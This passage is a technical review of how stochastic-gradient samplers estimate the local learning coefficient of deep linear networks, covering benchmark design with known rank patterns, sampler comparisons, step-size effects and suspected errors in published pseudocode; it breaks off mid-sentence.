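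The choice of β matters because the data are noisy. In a one-layer network with D weights and noisy labels, where L_n is the negative log-likelihood, the best fit to the data has a slightly lower loss than w_0 because it also fits some of the noise. This makes the expected estimate (1 − β)D/2 instead of D/2. The estimate would be zero at β = 1. With β = 1/log n it approaches D/2 as n grows, but slowly, and with a million data points it is still 7% too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland quote a theorem of Watanabe's that the estimator's bias also disappears in singular models as n grows.

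That theorem assumes a bounded neighbourhood in which no solution is more degenerate than w_0. The Gaussian pull makes distant weights less likely but doesn't exclude any. If γ stays fixed while n grows, the estimate from a perfect sampler should therefore approach the global coefficient, whichever solution is at the centre. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator gives the local value under suitable conditions on γ, but leave the conditions and the proof to future work.

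### One step of the sampler

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the samples by a random walk that starts at w_0. At each step it picks a random minibatch of the data, calculates the average loss L_B on this minibatch, and moves from w to

w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w_0)] + √ε η,

where ε is the step size and η is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term moves them back towards w_0, and the noise keeps them from settling. For very small ε, the weights eventually follow the density above.

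Since the walk starts at a minimum, its loss first rises and then levels off. The average should include only the steps after the loss has levelled off. Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of the steps and warn that even a slow rise in the loss can mean a serious underestimate.

No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly here, so the test compares its estimates with known values. The usual convergence proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that L_n for N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so this condition fails for every network with more than one layer. Far from the solutions, a step can overshoot them and land farther away than it started, and the weights can grow without limit.

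The step size and the number of steps also determine how local the estimate is. In a typical setting from the tests below, ε = 10⁻⁷, γ = 1 and the walk has 50,000 steps. The pull would need about 2/(εγ) = 20 million steps to have much effect. In a direction where the loss is constant, each weight drifts by about √(50,000 ε) ≈ 0.07. This is larger than the typical size of an entry in a layer of width 500, which is about 0.045 under common initialisation schemes. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe what determines the region that such a walk explores as a central open question.

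### The first tests on deep linear networks

Lau, Murfet and Wei first checked their estimator on models with two parameters and also applied it to a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights, whose true coefficient is unknown. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, then ran the first test on deep linear networks, soon after Aoyagi's formula made their true coefficients available. The later version of Lau and colleagues' paper includes the same test with the same settings.

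For each network, the researchers drew the number of layers and every width at random. They filled the matrices with independent normal entries and then, with probability ½ for each layer, reduced that layer to a rank drawn uniformly between zero and its maximum. They used the resulting weights as w_0. The inputs were uniform on [−10, 10] in each coordinate, and the labels were the network's outputs without noise.

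| Size class | Layers | Widths | Step size ε | SGLD steps | Data points n | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5·10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5·10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5·10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2·10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
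| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2·10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

The size classes give the approximate number of weights. All runs used minibatches of 500 and γ = 1. The number of runs depended on the available computing power, and some failed because the weights grew too large for the computer to represent.

Both papers give the variance of the random entries as 1, which can hardly be right for the largest class. Each layer of width 500 would multiply the length of a typical vector by about √500 ≈ 22, so 40 such layers would multiply it by about 10⁵⁴, far beyond the range of single-precision numbers. The first version of Hitchcock and Hoogland's paper follows the same procedure but uses a variance of 2 divided by the sum of the layer's two widths, which keeps the lengths roughly constant.

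Lau and colleagues conclude that the estimator is accurate up to 100 million weights. They plot the relative errors (λ − λ̂)/λ for each size class but do not report the values. A positive error here means an underestimate, whereas Hitchcock and Hoogland mostly use the opposite sign.

Furman and Lau also estimated λ at solutions found by training the network for 50,000 steps, and they reported similar accuracy. The trained weights solve the task only approximately, and the researchers had not chosen the ranks of the partial products, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the local value there.

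In another experiment, Furman and Lau followed the estimate during training. The networks had five inputs, five outputs, and hidden layers of equal width, and the target was ten times the diagonal matrix with entries 1 to 5. With small initial weights, training passes near a sequence of saddle points at which the product has rank one, then two, and so on. At regular intervals, they relabelled the data with the network's current outputs, which made its weights a solution, and ran 100 SGLD steps. The estimate rose whenever the training loss dropped to a new level.

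These rises cannot be changes in the exact coefficient if the hidden layers have at least five neurons. The product of randomly initialised layers normally has full rank throughout training, even while some of its singular values are tiny, and λ is 12.5 at every solution with an invertible 5×5 product. The estimate probably reflects how many singular values are large enough for the sampler to detect with this number of data points and steps.

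### Choosing the step size

Lau and colleagues say the step size is the most important setting. If it is too small, the loss has not levelled off by the end of the run and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the walk diverge. Larger networks needed smaller steps, as the table shows.

To detect these errors, they borrow a quantity from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. This older sampler proposes a move from w to w′ and accepts it with probability

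min(1, π(w′) q(w | w′) / (π(w) q(w′ | w))),

where π is the density to sample from and q(w′ | w) is the probability density of proposing w′ from w. Rejecting the other moves corrects the errors that finite steps cause. With minibatches such a correction is inefficient or ineffective, so Lau and colleagues never reject a move. They only calculate the probability, for example at one step in 20, and recommend a step size for which it averages between 0.9 and 0.95.

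To reach this range, they recommend a larger step when the value is too low and a smaller one when it is too high, which is backwards. A low value means that the steps are causing large errors, so the remedy is a smaller step. When the value is above the range, a larger step saves time.

In the deep linear test, Lau and colleagues chose one step size for each size class instead of tuning it for each run. Some runs had low acceptance probabilities, and their estimates may be poor. Estimates can also be negative if the walk reaches weights with a lower loss than w_0. A stronger pull toward w_0, set by a larger γ, prevents this, but if γ is too large the samples reflect the pull instead of the loss. Lau and colleagues suggest a γ between 1 and 10.

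### The global minimum as the wrong reference

The "true" values in these tests came from Aoyagi's formula for the global coefficient, but the sampler started at a random point of the zero-loss set. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the formula gives only a lower bound for the local value at such a point. Both earlier papers acknowledge the difference between the global and local values. The first version of Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark also used the formula for random points.

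In a network of five 10×10 layers, if one layer has rank 5 and the others are invertible, λ = 50 at that solution, while the global minimum for a rank-5 target is 45. A perfect estimator would appear 11% too high when compared with the minimum. If the singular layer is zero, λ is still 50 but the minimum is 30, and the same estimator would appear 67% too high. The error is always in this direction because no local value is below the minimum, so it can also make an estimator that is too low look accurate.

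Lau and colleagues' appendix describes how they drew the ranks but does not list them, so the frequency of such points has to be calculated. A network with N layers has exactly one reduced layer with probability N/2^N, which is 50% for two layers, 16% for five and 1% for ten. Averaged over the numbers of layers in the table, this probability is about 32% in the smallest class, 17% in the next two, and between 2% and 8% in the three largest. A single layer of rank zero is much rarer, because zero is only one of many possible ranks.

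Smaller gaps are more common. In a network of equal width with d − r ≥ N, λ reaches its global minimum only if every layer loses at least one dimension. According to the local formula, a single invertible layer puts λ above that minimum. Under this recipe, all five layers of a five-layer network lose rank in only one case out of 32.

For instance, suppose that three of five 10×10 layers have ranks 2, 5 and 7, that their kernels and images are in general position, and that the other two layers are invertible. The product has rank 2, so together the layers must lose eight dimensions. The best division among the three singular layers is 3, 3 and 2, which gives λ = 39.5. The global minimum, which spreads the losses over all five layers, is 37.5, about 5% lower.

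These calculations do not apply exactly to Lau and colleagues' networks, whose widths varied. A wide hidden layer can remove the gap. For example, with widths 10, 30 and 10 and B = 0, the zero-loss set has only one component and λ is 50 everywhere. But the recipe did not ensure that the random points had the global value, so the test cannot show whether an error of a few per cent came from the sampler or from the reference.

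### Test points with known ranks

In the 2026 revision, Hitchcock and Hoogland choose the ranks first and construct the weights from them. All layers have the same width d. Each W_k starts as a matrix of zeros and ones with at most one 1 in each row and column. Such a matrix sends every basis vector to a basis vector or to zero, so the tuple of matrices is already a lace diagram, though its dots are in shuffled order.

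For a special point, they draw N and d from given ranges and r uniformly from the whole numbers between 0 and d/2. Every layer is the diagonal matrix with r ones followed by zeros. Every partial product then has rank r, so the point lies in the smallest stratum, and its coefficient is the global one. Hitchcock and Hoogland apply Aoyagi's selection rule with a constraint solver, but for equal widths the value is easy to calculate by hand. Ten layers of width 1,000 with r = 300 must lose 700 dimensions, 70 in each layer, which gives

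λ = ½·300·1,700 + ¼(700² + 10·70²) = 389,750.

For a generic point, they draw the rank of each layer separately from 1 to d, place that many ones on the diagonal, and shuffle the rows and columns. If the product of all layers is zero, they start again. Here is a possible draw with three layers of width four, written as the paths of its basis vectors:

| Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
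| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | – |
| 3 | – | – | – |
| – | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| – | – | – | 1 |
| – | – | – | 3 |

The first row means that W_1 sends basis vector 1 to vector 2, W_2 sends vector 2 to vector 1, and W_3 sends vector 1 to vector 4. The rank of W_j···W_{i+1} is the number of rows with an entry in both column i and column j. The layers have ranks 3, 4 and 2, W_2W_1 has rank 3, W_3W_2 has rank 2, and the whole product has rank 1. The layers must lose three dimensions in total. The second is invertible, so it loses none, and the first can lose only one, so the losses are 1, 0 and 2. The local coefficient is λ = ½(16 − 2) = 7, while the global minimum for these widths and this target rank is 6.5.

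A "generic" draw here can still have the minimum λ, and its matrices need not be in general position in the sense of algebraic geometry. The product of two shuffled layers of ranks ρ_1 and ρ_2 has rank about ρ_1ρ_2/d, whereas for matrices in general position it would have rank min(ρ_1, ρ_2). For two wide layers, comparing this rank with the condition ρ ≤ (d + r)/2 from the two-layer formula shows that about 39% of generic draws have the global coefficient.

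The targets at the two kinds of points also tend to differ in rank. At special points, r averages about d/4. With five shuffled layers of width 40, r averages only about 1.4 before Hitchcock and Hoogland discard the draws with product zero. Special and generic points therefore tend to differ in the rank of the target as well as in their position on the zero-loss set.

### Random changes of basis

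Weights made of zeros and ones would be an unusual starting point for a sampler, so Hitchcock and Hoogland replace each W_k with P_k W_k P_{k−1}^(−1), where P_0, …, P_N are random invertible matrices. This does not change the rank pattern, λ, or m.

Each P_k is a product USV. U and V are drawn independently and uniformly from all orthogonal matrices, and S is diagonal with entries e^t, where t is uniform between −½ and ½. The singular values of P_k therefore lie between e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 and e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65. Hitchcock and Hoogland chose this range by trial and error, because larger ranges can produce weights that make the network or the sampler unstable.

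The narrow range also prevents partial products from having tiny nonzero singular values that a sampler or a numerical rank test could treat as zero. In a partial product, all the inner matrices cancel and only P_j and P_i^(−1) remain, so its nonzero singular values lie between e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 and e ≈ 2.72, however many layers it contains. By contrast, the smallest singular values of products of many independent Gaussian matrices, as in the first tests, shrink exponentially with depth.

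### Why generic tests stay small

For a special point, Aoyagi's formula gives the true value at any size. For a generic point, Hitchcock and Hoogland list the maximal rank patterns above the point's own. A solver first finds a pattern with the largest sum of entries among all those above the point's own with the same r, and this pattern must be maximal. They then require the next pattern to exceed this one in at least one entry and solve again, repeating until no pattern remains.

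This takes one integer program for every maximal pattern. A network with ten layers of width 32 has about 10,000 weights, and if the target has rank one, its zero-loss set has more than 273 million components. A generic point lies on only some of them, but the list soon becomes too long. The generic tests therefore stop at about 10,000 weights, while the special ones reach 100 million.

The greedy procedure for assigning lost dimensions removes this limit. Reading the ranks from the zeros and ones only requires following each basis vector through the layers. For 40 layers of width 1,600, which have about 100 million weights, the assignment takes fewer than 20 million comparisons. On small networks, the integer programs can be used to check the code.

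One of the two remaining obstacles would be the way Hitchcock and Hoogland draw generic points. Each shuffled layer keeps about half of the surviving basis vectors on average, so deep products are almost always zero. With 40 layers of width 1,600, the procedure would need more than 600 million attempts on average to find a nonzero product. Drawing the segments of the lace diagram directly, starting with r full-length ones, would avoid this problem.

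The greedy procedure also relies on the same local formula as the integer programs, and this formula lacks a general proof. A benchmark could mark the points where the value is proved, since an error at any other point could in principle come from the formula rather than the estimator.

The sampling takes a manageable amount of compute. In the first version of the benchmark, 100 runs in the largest size class took about seven hours on one H100 GPU.

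### Errors that are easy to miss

Some mistakes in such a test produce plausible numbers instead of a crash. It is safest to record the rank pattern before the change of basis, as Hitchcock and Hoogland do. After the change, a zero singular value usually appears as a small rounding error, so code that counts every nonzero singular value would report all layers as invertible and λ = d²/2 at every point. With singular values of P_k between 0.61 and 1.65, a threshold of 0.1 separates the truly nonzero singular values from rounding errors. If t ranged from −5 to 5 instead, the nonzero singular values of a partial product could differ by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million, and single-precision arithmetic could not distinguish the smallest of them from zero.

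Another such mistake is using the transpose of P_{k−1} in place of its inverse. The two are equal for orthogonal matrices, but not once S stretches some directions. Each layer would still have the intended rank, but the inner matrices would no longer cancel, so a product that should be zero could become nonzero. Checking the ranks of all partial products reveals this error, while checking only single layers does not.

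The matrices P_0 and P_N also change the product of the layers, so the labels must come from the new product. Otherwise, w_0 would no longer be a solution.

The baseline L_n(w_0) must also be accurate, because the estimator multiplies any error in it by nβ, which is about 72,000 for a million data points. Lau and colleagues calculate it on the full dataset. The first version of Hitchcock and Hoogland's paper describes calculating it on the first minibatch of 500, with label noise of variance ¼. For a network of width 100, the noise in this baseline alone would give the estimate a standard deviation of about 11,000, although λ is at most 5,000. This setup could not produce results as accurate as theirs, so the experiments probably used noise-free labels or a better baseline.

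Even with an exact baseline, label noise of this size lowers the expected estimate for a one-layer network by 3.6% at a million data points. Noise-free labels, as in Lau and colleagues' test, avoid both problems.

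## Do samplers recover the right value at more and less degenerate points?

In Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, plain SGLD estimates the local learning coefficient accurately at generic points but underestimates it at special ones. Two variants that adapt their step sizes overestimate it at generic points but are the best samplers at special points in large networks.

For each sampler and step size, the researchers estimated λ in 100 randomly drawn networks. They ran one chain per network, choosing to test more networks rather than repeat chains on the same one. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps with a million data points, minibatches of 500 and γ = 1. They averaged the minibatch losses over the last tenth of the steps.

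The experiments tested special points in networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. They compared more and less degenerate points only in small networks, with depths and widths drawn from the same ranges for both. The experiments in the paper's first version took about 1,000 GPU hours in total.

The five samplers differ in how they turn a minibatch gradient into a step:

| Sampler | Step |
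|---|---|
| SGLD | Uses one fixed step size for all weights, with fresh Gaussian noise at every step |
| RMSPropSGLD | Divides each weight's step size by the root mean square of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move faster |
| AdamSGLD | Does the same, and also replaces the current gradient by a running average |
| SGHMC (stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) | Gives the weights momentum, which friction damps and noise restores |
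| SGNHT (stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat) | Also uses momentum, but adjusts the friction to hold the average kinetic energy at a target |

### Results by type of point

In the small networks, every sampler's estimates varied more at special points than at generic ones. The average errors followed different patterns:

| Sampler | Generic points | Special points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low |
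| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | Systematically too high | Accurate or slightly too high |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate | Similar accuracy, but less precise |

Hitchcock and Hoogland judge SGHMC and SGNHT the best of the five samplers across both kinds of points. They have no explanation for why the adaptive samplers overestimate at generic points. They write in the text that this bias appears to be absent at special points, but in the figure captions they mention a mild overestimate there too. They plot the errors but give no table of values.

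The ranking of the samplers changes with network size. At special points in networks with 1 million weights or more, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD have the best combination of small average error and small spread. Their lead is clear at 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million and doubtful at 100,000. Nobody knows whether they also lead at generic points in large networks, because the benchmark has no such points. This gap matters in practice because *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), for example, estimates the coefficient in transformers with preconditioned SGLD, the family to which RMSPropSGLD belongs.

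### Step sizes and divergence

At special points, all five samplers have some step size at which the average error is close to zero, but this is weak evidence that they work. Small steps make the estimate too low and large steps make it too high, so the average error has to cross zero somewhere in between, unless the walk diverges first. Two unrelated errors may cancel at that crossing. A sampler that works should be accurate over a range of step sizes.

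By this standard the adaptive samplers do better, because they are accurate over a wider range of step sizes. A significant fraction of SGLD runs diverge at the step sizes where its average error is close to zero. In the small networks, a larger step size made more SGLD runs fail without significantly improving the estimates at special points.

The comparison of special and generic points also used the true values of λ for tuning. For each sampler and each kind of point, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size with the best average accuracy. Only SGHMC had different step sizes for the two kinds of points. This tuning is impossible in a network whose λ is unknown, so it also matters whether a bad step size is easy to detect. When the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD returns estimates orders of magnitude above the largest possible λ, which is half the number of weights, and its loss has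 large spikes. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign of a problem.

Many applications only need to know which of two coefficients is larger. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measure the order-preservation rate, the proportion of pairs of networks whose estimates are in the same order as their true values. In the larger networks the adaptive samplers again do better over a wider range of step sizes. They also reach a good rate at step sizes too small to give accurate values, as one would expect if all the estimates are too low by a similar factor.

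But much of this order comes from differences in network size. If widths range uniformly from 500 to 2,000, λ varies mostly with the square of the width, and ranking special points by width alone would order roughly nine in ten pairs correctly. A high rate therefore does not show that a sampler can distinguish two solutions of the same network, such as P and Q in the three-layer example. Testing that would require comparing points in different strata of one zero-loss set.

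### The multiplicity correction

The downward correction for a multiplicity m above 1 follows from the integral Z(b) of exp(−bK) near the solution. As Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives in detail, Z(b) behaves like a constant times b^(−λ)(log b)^(m−1) for large b. The average of K under the density proportional to exp(−bK) is −d(log Z)/db. Multiplying it by b gives

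b E[K] ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log b,

and the estimator uses b = nβ.

With five 7×7 layers and B = 0, the layers must lose seven dimensions in total. The most even split is 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so λ = ¼(49 + 11) = 15, and Aoyagi's formula gives m = 7. With a million data points, the expected estimate is therefore too low by about 6/11.2 ≈ 0.54, or 3.6%.

This figure is only approximate. With inputs uniform on [−10, 10], as in the first version of the benchmark, the loss is 100/3 times K near the solution. Using b = (100/3)nβ ≈ 2.4 million instead changes the correction to 0.41. The two values differ only in terms that the formula neglects, but those terms shrink slowly.

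The correction cannot be the main reason for SGLD's low estimates at special points. It is a property of the distribution, so it affects every sampler that draws from this distribution correctly. If it were large, SGHMC and SGNHT would also give estimates that are too low, unless some other error raised them. The correction also matters less in wider networks, because m is at most N²/4 + 1 for N layers of equal width, however large λ is. For ten layers of width 32 with r = 8, about the largest size in the generic tests, λ = 383 and m = 25, so the correction is about 2.1, or 0.6%.

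Noisy labels would add another shared error. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) derives a term that lowers the expected estimate by about ν/log n, where the singular fluctuation ν measures how much the log-likelihoods of single data points vary over the posterior. In a one-layer network, ν = D/2, which gives the factor 1 − β found earlier. The estimate also varies between datasets by an amount of order 1/√(log n), as *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) shows for a related estimator. Both effects come from fitting label noise, so they disappear without it.

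### Slow directions at special points

A more likely cause of SGLD's shortfall is that 50,000 steps are too few at special points. Near such a point, K is comparable to

r(2d − r) squares + ‖C_N···C_1‖²,

where the C_k are small matrices of width d − r that all vanish at the solution. The squares contribute ½r(2d − r) to λ and settle within a few steps. The other term contributes the rest, but it stays tiny until all N matrices have grown.

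A single product of j weights shows how long this takes. Write A = (100/3)nβ ≈ 2.4 million. The loss begins to restrain the weights when A(x_1···x_j)² is about 1, which requires each weight to be of size A^(−1/(2j)). A random walk with step size ε needs about A^(−1/j)/ε steps to get there. For ε = 10⁻⁷:

| Weights in the product | Size that each must reach | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 4 |
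| 2 | 0.025 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 75,000 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 530,000 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 2.3 million |

In wide networks many such products add up in each entry, which shortens these times, but not always by enough. With five 7×7 layers started at zero, each weight has a variance of about 0.005 after 50,000 steps of size 10⁻⁷, so the expected squared norm of the product is 7·(7·0.005)⁵. Averaging over the last tenth of the run then gives an estimate of about 0.7 instead of 15, a far larger error than the 3.6% from the multiplicity.

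The stiff directions prevent SGLD from taking larger steps. In a direction where the sampled potential, nβ times the loss, is kx²/2, each step multiplies x by 1 − εk/2 before adding noise. The walk is unstable if ε exceeds 4/k. Each entry in the r × r corner of the product depends to first order on one weight in every layer, which gives a direction with k = 2NA. For ten layers, this limits ε to 8.3·10⁻⁸, before the random changes of basis.

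In the example with ten layers of width 32 and r = 8, the squares contribute ½·8·56 = 224 to λ, and the product of small matrices should contribute the other 159. But at every stable step size, this product is still practically zero after 50,000 steps. SGLD with a small step size would therefore give an estimate near 224, which is 42% too low.

Sampling is usually easier at generic points, because segments that pass through several layers let a few small weights connect an input to an output. At special points, a chain between isolated dots needs one small weight for every layer. The three-layer generic point of width four from the description of the benchmark, with λ = 7, is an extreme case, since the loss is quadratic in 14 directions and these account for the whole coefficient. At a special point with the same widths and target rank, the quadratic directions account for only 3.5 of λ =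 6.5. Deeper generic points often need products of two or three small weights, but these grow much sooner than products of ten small weights.

This would also explain the larger spread at special points. Until the loss limits the growth of the small matrices, the slow part of the estimate grows like (ε × number of steps)^N. The same step size can therefore be adequate for a shallow network and far too small for a deep one. Ordinary sampling noise is a less likely cause, since for m = 1 the rescaled loss has mean and variance λ. With λ = 383, a single independent draw would typically be within about 5% of the mean.

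Momentum helps with slow directions. In a flat direction, the variance of SGHMC with friction α grows by about 2ε/α per step, compared with ε for SGLD. With α = 0.1, this growth is 20 times faster than SGLD's, and the stability limit in a stiff direction is nearly twice as high. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD help by taking larger steps where gradients are small. A shortfall caused by slow directions would therefore affect SGLD most, which fits the results.

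Running SGLD for ten or a hundred times as many steps at the same step size would test directly whether slow directions cause the shortfall at special points. If they do, the shortfall should shrink, and it should take longest to shrink in deep networks with narrow C_k. Plotting the existing errors against depth would be a quicker check.

### Errors from finite steps

SGLD with a constant step size has the wrong limiting distribution even for simple convex losses. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) therefore expects the estimator to be biased by an amount that depends on the step size. In a quadratic direction the size of this error is easy to calculate. The variance settles at

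1/k · 1/(1 − εk/4)

instead of 1/k, so the direction contributes more than ½ to the estimate. For k = 2A and ε = 10⁻⁷, the excess is about 14%. Minibatches add to it, because the inputs in a batch of size M only approximate the full second-moment matrix. For layers of width d, this multiplies εk/4 by about 1 + d/M, which is 3 for width 1,000 and batches of 500. Wider networks therefore need smaller steps.

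Finite steps raise the estimates, so they cannot cause SGLD's shortfall, but they can hide it. In the ten-layer example, suppose the slow part contributes nothing. The 64 stiffest directions contribute more as the step size approaches the stability limit. At a step size of about 6.8·10⁻⁸, just over 80% of that limit, they contribute about 174 instead of 32, and the total estimate reaches the true value of 383 only because two large errors cancel. This calculation treats the curvature as constant, but it matches Hitchcock and Hoogland's finding that the step sizes with the smallest average error for SGLD were also ones where many runs diverged.

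Label noise would make the problem far worse. At ε = 10⁻⁷, with the label noise variance of ¼ described in the first version, minibatch gradient noise would add almost nine times as much variance to each step as the Gaussian noise does, making estimates in quadratic directions about ten times too high. This is another sign that the experiments used noise-free labels.

Furman and Lau checked for finite-step errors in a small network by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which corrects them. The network had ten inputs, ten outputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. With a step size of 10⁻⁵ and between 100 and 100,000 data points, the two samplers gave matching estimates. This is good evidence against a large finite-step error in that network, but the comparison would not reveal directions that SGLD explores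 slowly, because both samplers explore them at a similar rate.

### Problems with the printed algorithms

The good results of SGHMC and SGNHT come with a complication. In the pseudocode that Hitchcock and Hoogland give for SGHMC, the momentum p changes by

−(ε/2)∇U − αp + √(2αε) η,

where U is the full potential, including the pull towards the solution. With this amount of noise, the gradient should have the factor ε instead of ε/2. In a quadratic direction the printed step gives a variance of 2/k instead of 1/k for small ε. A run that has fully settled would therefore return about 2λ.

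The pseudocode for SGNHT has the same factor. It also adjusts the friction using ‖p‖ where the kinetic energy requires ‖p‖².

The results stand if the experiments used the standard steps and only the pseudocode is wrong. If the code matches the pseudocode, SGHMC and SGNHT may have been accurate only because short runs offset the doubling, and the tuning would have favoured step sizes where this happens. Running the code on a one-layer network, where λ = D/2 and there are no slow directions, would show within minutes whether the code has the same mistakes.

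The adaptive samplers, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, may overestimate the learning coefficient because their pseudocode omits a drift term. A sampler whose step size depends on its position needs this term to keep the right distribution. In one dimension, omitting it divides the density by the local step size. The sampler then spends too much time where steps are small, which for these two samplers is where gradients are large and the loss is usually high.

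In the extreme case where a single weight's step size is inversely proportional to its current gradient, a quadratic direction contributes 1 to the estimate instead of ½. The real samplers average squared gradients over many steps, which weakens the effect. This bias would explain overestimates in general, but not why they are smaller or absent at special points. Explaining that needs a further assumption, for example that slow directions lower the estimates there and partly offset the bias. Adding the missing term and repeating the generic tests would show how much it matters.

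### Drift to other strata

A walk can also leave the stratum where it started. Larsson studies this for the continuous-time version of SGLD, without minibatches, as the inverse temperature goes to infinity. The limiting motion stays on the zero-loss set and is probably pulled towards points with smaller λ, or with the same λ and larger m. Larsson identifies the motion on each stratum but leaves open whether the original process converges to it.

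For the two-weight loss (ab)², the pull comes from fluctuations across the zero-loss set. If a is not zero, b fluctuates around zero with a variance proportional to 1/a². Because b varies more when a is closer to zero, the average force pulls a towards the origin, where the two lines of zero loss cross. In SGLD, this pull moves a by about ε/(2a) per step. Starting from a = 1 with ε = 10⁻⁷, it moves a by only 0.0025 in 50,000 steps, while random noise typically moves a by 0.07. Wider networks have more directions across the zero-loss set, so the pull could be stronger there.

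But this drift has the wrong sign to explain either of the main errors. Special points already have the smallest λ on the zero-loss set, so moving to another stratum cannot lower it. At a generic point, where λ is larger, moving to a more degenerate stratum would make the estimate too low, but the adaptive samplers' estimates are too high. Drift remains a concern for much longer runs, which would reduce the problem of slow directions but give the walk more time to leave the neighbourhood it is supposed to measure.

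### Why the usual convergence theorems do not apply

The usual convergence theorems for SGLD limit the growth of the gradient in one of two ways. One common condition requires the gradient to be Lipschitz, meaning that its change between two points is at most a constant times their distance. Another requires a function V ≥ 1 with bounded second derivatives such that

‖∇V‖² + ‖∇log π‖² ≤ C·V

everywhere, where π is the density to sample from and C is a constant.

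Both conditions fail for a deep linear network with N > 1 layers, because its loss has degree 2N. The first condition requires a Lipschitz gradient, which can grow only linearly with distance, but in some directions the network's gradient grows like the distance to the power 2N − 1. The second fails because V can grow at most quadratically, while the squared gradient grows like the distance to the power 4N − 2 in those directions.

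A sampler may still work when a sufficient condition fails, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite negative results. One is a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues, under which the full-gradient version of SGLD diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly. For example, if the loss is (ab)² and both weights equal x, a step without noise changes them to x(1 − εAx²). For ε = 10⁻⁷, this is larger in magnitude than x once |x| exceeds about 2.9. Each later step then overshoots further, and the weights grow without limit.

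These results are consistent with the accurate estimates in the benchmark, because a walk that starts near zero and typically moves each weight by 0.07 is very unlikely to reach 2.9 within 50,000 steps, even if it would get there eventually. Other researchers have proposed "tamed" versions of the algorithm that limit the size of the gradient step. This addresses this kind of divergence but does not speed up movement along the slow directions.

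The benchmark runs do not restrict the weights to a bounded region, where the gradient would be Lipschitz and convergence theorems may be provable. The Gaussian pull is too weak to confine the weights within 50,000 steps. Watanabe's theorem about the estimator does not cover these runs either, because it also assumes exact samples. The missing result is a local theorem on how long a walk must run to explore the neighbourhood of a degenerate solution, and how long after that it remains there. As of August 2026, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) still described SGLD-based estimation as having no guarantee of convergence.

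## What kinds of degeneracy does this test leave out?

In deep linear networks, λ equals half the local codimension at every solution where its value has been proved. In other models, λ can be much smaller than half the local codimension. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge this as a limitation of their benchmark, because a sampler can do well on linear networks without being tested on every kind of degeneracy.

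The simplest case this test leaves out is the loss x⁴ in one variable. Its only zero is x = 0, so half the codimension is ½. The region x⁴ ≤ ε is an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. With higher powers of x, λ gets arbitrarily close to zero, while the codimension stays at 1.

The loss of a linear network can grow quartically in some directions. For example, the width-one loss (ab)² equals x⁴ along the line a = b = x. But most of the nearly optimal volume lies near the two axes, where the loss is quadratic, and this volume determines λ. Samplers in the benchmark therefore have to handle slow growth, but the correct λ always agrees with a count of dimensions.

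### What an estimator could get right by counting

According to the local formula, an estimator that always returned half the local codimension would be exact at every test point in the benchmark, but on x⁴ it would return twice the true value.

A cruder estimator could estimate the local learning coefficient as half the rank of the Hessian, treating every direction that is flat to second order as a direction of zero loss. In networks of equal width, this estimate is correct if and only if the solution lies on a single component. Where components cross, the Hessian has more flat directions than the largest component has dimensions, and the estimate is too low.

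With two or more layers, every special point is a crossing. The Hessian there has rank r(2d − r), so for ten layers of width 1,000 and r = 300, the estimate, which is half the Hessian's rank, would be 255,000 instead of 389,750. With two layers, a generic point lies on a single component when every basis vector that W_2 maps to zero is in the image of W_1. For width 28, near the middle of the tested range, this happens in about 15% of draws, and it is much rarer with more layers. At other generic points the error can be moderate. For example, two layers of width 40 and rank 20 with a product of rank 10 would give 600 instead of 687.5.

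The benchmark can therefore expose an estimator that relies on the Hessian alone, but not one that finds the right number of dimensions and the wrong rate of growth.

### Repeated weights

In a product of separate layers, no term contains the same weight more than once. But if two layers of width one share a weight w, the network computes w²x, and the loss for the target B = 0 is w⁴. Similar repetition lowers λ in two larger families of models for which λ is known.

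The polynomial networks in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* have only two parameters, θ_1 and θ_2. Every layer multiplies by the same symmetric 2×2 matrix W, with θ_1 + θ_2 and θ_2² on the diagonal and θ_1² off the diagonal. Between layers, the network raises each coordinate to a fixed power, such as 2. The target is the zero function, which the network computes at θ = 0.

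With one layer, the loss is comparable to

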